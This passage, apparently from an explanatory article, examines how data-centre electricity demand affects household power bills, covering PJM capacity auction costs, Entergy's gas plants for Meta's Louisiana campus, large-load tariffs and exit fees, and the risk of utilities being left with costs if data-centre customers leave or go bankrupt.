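Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much of this is due to data centres by recalculating each auction without their demand. According to Utility Dive, it attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38 per cent, to data centres, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four. For the household in the table, 38 per cent of the 2028 price is about $135 a year.

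That estimate is probably somewhat too high. As Power Magazine explains, customers do not pay the full $16.4 billion, because some suppliers own power plants or have separate contracts with them. The recalculation also keeps the power plants' offers the same, but at lower prices some owners would have closed plants, which would have pushed the price back up.

The monitor estimated that data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to capacity costs from January to July 2026, or 9 per cent of the wholesale cost of power, according to Utility Dive (2026). At that rate, a home that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $105 a year. The total wholesale cost rose by $36.96 per megawatt-hour from the same months of 2025, so the data centres' effect on capacity costs explains at most 28 per cent of the rise. Data centres also raise energy and transmission prices, which the estimate excludes.

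But other things have raised prices too. PJM's wholesale power cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54 per cent, Utility Dive reports. By the monitor's figures, energy accounted for more than half of that increase and capacity for about a third. Energy costs depend heavily on the price of natural gas, which was much higher in 2025 than in 2024.

In *Full of Cold Air*, written for SemiAnalysis, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame PJM itself for most of the roughly 20 per cent rise in its residents' power bills. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their estimate is compatible with the monitor's, because data centres are a large cause of the shortage and a badly designed auction makes a shortage more expensive. PJM fell 6.5 gigawatts short of its target in the auction for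 2027, which it blamed on data-centre demand and supply-chain problems.

Data centres that did not exist at the time of the 2027 auction accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in that auction, according to Utility Dive. If a bust stopped those projects, later auctions would be cheaper, but PJM has already set the price for 2027. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM in November 2026 to postpone its December auction until it took data centres out of the forecast.

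A data centre can pay for all the capacity it uses and still raise its neighbours' bills. Suppose households and other businesses buy 100 units at $200 each. Data centres then buy 10 units, and the price rises to $300 for everyone. The data centres pay $3,000, and the other customers pay $10,000 more than before. Most of that extra money goes to the owners of existing power plants.

### Can data centres make electricity cheaper?

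New demand can also lower bills, because it spreads the cost of existing lines and plants over more customers. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $3 billion a year and sells 30 billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to recover 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $0.5 billion a year in fixed costs, the average fixed cost falls to 8.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it adds $1.5 billion, the average rises to 11.25 cents.

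Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared American states between 2019 and 2024 and found that electricity prices tended to rise less where use grew more. In North Dakota, where use grew by almost 40 per cent, partly because of data centres, prices fell after adjusting for inflation. But a utility with spare capacity can add customers cheaply, so this pattern is a poor guide to what happens when a utility has to build a plant for each new data centre.

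New gas plants have become more expensive. The first three gas plants for Meta's campus in Louisiana were to cost $3.2 billion for 2,262 megawatts, or about $1,400 per kilowatt. The next seven should cost $12.9 billion for 5.2 gigawatts, according to S&P Global, or about $2,500 per kilowatt.

Grid construction for data centres can also raise other customers' bills. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimates that PJM's customers will pay more than $4 billion for data-centre connections that regulators approved in 2024. Utilities usually spread the cost of these connections across all customers, so households pay for them whether or not the data centre succeeds.

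### Meta's gas plants in Louisiana

Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, plans ten gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus. Together they could supply about 7,500 megawatts, roughly six times what New Orleans uses on a hot summer day (Axios, *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise*, 2026). Regulators approved three of the plants in August 2025 over the objections of consumer, environmental and industrial groups (S&P Global, *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center*, 2025). Walmart, also an Entergy customer, and the Sierra Club supported the settlement on the plants.

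Meta's first contract lasts 15 years, with up to three extensions of five years each, but the plants should last 30 years. In *Direct Testimony*, written for two groups opposed to the plan, Kunkel (2025) points out that only 48 per cent of the construction cost would be paid off by 2041. At the original price, the rest is about $1.7 billion.

Under Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), Laidley, the Meta subsidiary that is the customer on the power contract, owes a termination fee if it ends the contract before it expires in November 2041. Entergy also has to enforce guarantees from Laidley's parent and a credit insurance policy. The guarantees matter because Meta sold 80 per cent of the campus two months after the approval. Meta can leave its lease there from 2033, but Laidley should still owe either the minimum monthly charges or the fee.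 Both the fee and the guarantees are confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether they would cover the cost.

If Meta stays until 2041 and doesn't renew, it owes nothing more. The settlement treats the plants as "system resources for all ELL customers", and Entergy can recover the cost of building them as long as it spent the money prudently.

Entergy argues that its customers would want the plants even without Meta. Entergy executive Larry Hand called them "a gift paid for by Meta" that could replace ageing generators in 2041, BIZ Magazine reports. Entergy calculated that customers would still be better off overall if Meta left, because it could avoid building four gas plants that it expected to need between 2041 and 2044.

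Kunkel objects that those four plants were not in Entergy's 2023 long-term plan. If demand grew only 0.94 per cent a year, the rate in one forecast for the regional grid, about half of the expected saving could disappear. Meta also has to give only 12 months' notice, while a large gas plant takes 40 months to build, so Entergy could start on replacements before learning that it doesn't need them. The settlement partly deals with this by requiring Entergy to establish Meta's plans before it applies for a plant that depends on them. Kunkel recommended a 25-year contract, but the first contract still ends after 15 years.

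The possible loss grows with the seven additional plants. Their contracts last 15 to 20 years, according to Davante Lewis, a state regulator. If the contracts last 20 years and Entergy recovers the $12.9 billion cost evenly over 30, a third of it, or $4.3 billion, would still be outstanding when they end. Including the first three plants, about $6 billion would be at risk, almost twice the $3.3 billion that Entergy Louisiana needed from all its customers in 2025. This is the most that customers could have to repay, before Entergy's return, if the plants cost what Entergy expects and nobody else needs them.

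The benefits Entergy promises are smaller but more likely. Entergy estimates that Meta's two agreements will save other customers $2.65 billion, most of it over 20 years. That is about $130 million a year, or 4 per cent of its 2025 revenue needs.

Some costs have already appeared. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the approved plants is over its original budget. Customers will also share the nearly $550 million cost of a transmission line and related works. Entergy wants to buy Cottonwood, a 21-year-old gas plant in Texas, for $1.8 billion. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission, told it that the purchase could add $8 or more to the average bill, and that Entergy needs the plant to cover the period before Meta's own plants open. Entergy and Meta deny this and say the need predated Meta's project. By July an analyst thought the purchase was "increasingly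 in doubt", according to *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant* (Walton, 2026).

The commission plans to vote on the seven plants on 16 December 2026. Local groups have asked a judge to stop the vote because they say the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). In August, the commissioners voted 3–1 against allowing subpoenas for Meta's figures on jobs and power demand (McEwen 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). Without the demand figures, outsiders can't easily check how much of the new capacity Meta will need.

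### Minimum payments and exit fees

Many utilities now write protections like Meta's into a large-load tariff, a standard contract for very large users. AEP Ohio, the utility around Columbus, introduced one in 2025. For up to 12 years, a new data centre that needs more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity it requested, even if it uses less. It must also show that it can afford the payments, and it owes a fee if it cancels. Requests for new connections then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been speculative.

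AEP Ohio owns power lines but not power plants, so its tariff cannot protect households from higher capacity prices. In Virginia, Dominion Energy owns both. From 2027 its large new customers will sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 per cent of their share of the lines and 60 per cent of their share of the plants. A gas plant that lasts 30 years would still have about half its cost outstanding when a 14-year contract ended.

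An exit fee may be too small to protect other customers. Suppose the data centre with the $3 billion plant leaves after five years, when $2.5 billion is outstanding. A fee equal to three years of payments would raise about $0.9 billion, but the other customers would need about $1.8 billion to be as well off as if the data centre had stayed for all 15 years.

### Federal rules and company pledges

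In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Joseph Bowring, who runs PJM's market monitor, thinks they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because the capacity auction sets one price for everyone. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction with 15-year contracts.

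In a similar move, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told the grid operator PJM in December 2025 to write rules that make data-centre developers pay their share, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026). In August 2026 PJM asked the commission to approve an extra auction to fill the capacity shortfall, but said the plan would work only if states protected their own households from cost shifts, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026).

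Long contracts would help lower today's prices by getting new plants built, but they would also bring a risk like Louisiana's to PJM. If a utility signed for 15 years of capacity for a data centre that closed after five, it would still have to pay for the other ten. Its household customers would have to cover that cost unless the state had made the data centre or the utility's shareholders responsible.

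### What if the customer cannot pay?

Most of these protections depend on the customer being able to pay. Meta can, and its guarantee makes the Louisiana contract fairly safe until 2041. At other sites, the customer may be an AI lab with no credit rating, a developer, or an SPV that owns nothing except one campus.

| Protection | A rich customer leaves | A weak customer goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
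| Minimum payments and exit fee | The utility collects them | The utility joins the queue of creditors |
| Guarantee from a parent company | The parent pays | Worth little if the parent is also weak |
| Cash deposit or bank letter of credit | Covers the bill up to its limit | Covers the bill up to its limit |
| Payment for lines before construction | The cost is already covered | The cost is already covered |

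American bankruptcy law lets a failed company abandon a contract. The utility can claim damages, but its only collateral is usually the company's deposit, while the lenders have a claim on the building. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines and a substation for a developer, which promises to pay $40 million a year for 12 years but fails after three payments. Ignoring interest, the utility has yet to recover $180 million. A deposit of one year's payments would leave other customers to pay $140 million, while a deposit of half the promised total, $240 million, would cover the full amount.

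The loss may be temporary. A lender that takes over the building needs electricity to sell or rent it, which gives the utility some bargaining power, and a new tenant could start paying for the same lines. But, as at Nvidia's site in Ohio, a new tenant would be much harder to find in an industry-wide slump.

Google's and Nvidia's guarantees also cover some of the power payments that Anthropic and OpenAI owe, but Nvidia's starts only when the buildings are ready. So a utility that begins building lines in 2027 for a campus opening in 2029 needs separate financial security for those two years.

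PJM's staff have suggested that large customers should post financial security for the capacity they plan to buy, according to Utility Dive. Large deposits would protect households most if they came from the labs and developers most likely to fail, but those companies would also find it hardest to raise the cash. Some would have to borrow the deposit or find a richer company to guarantee it, and others would not get a connection.
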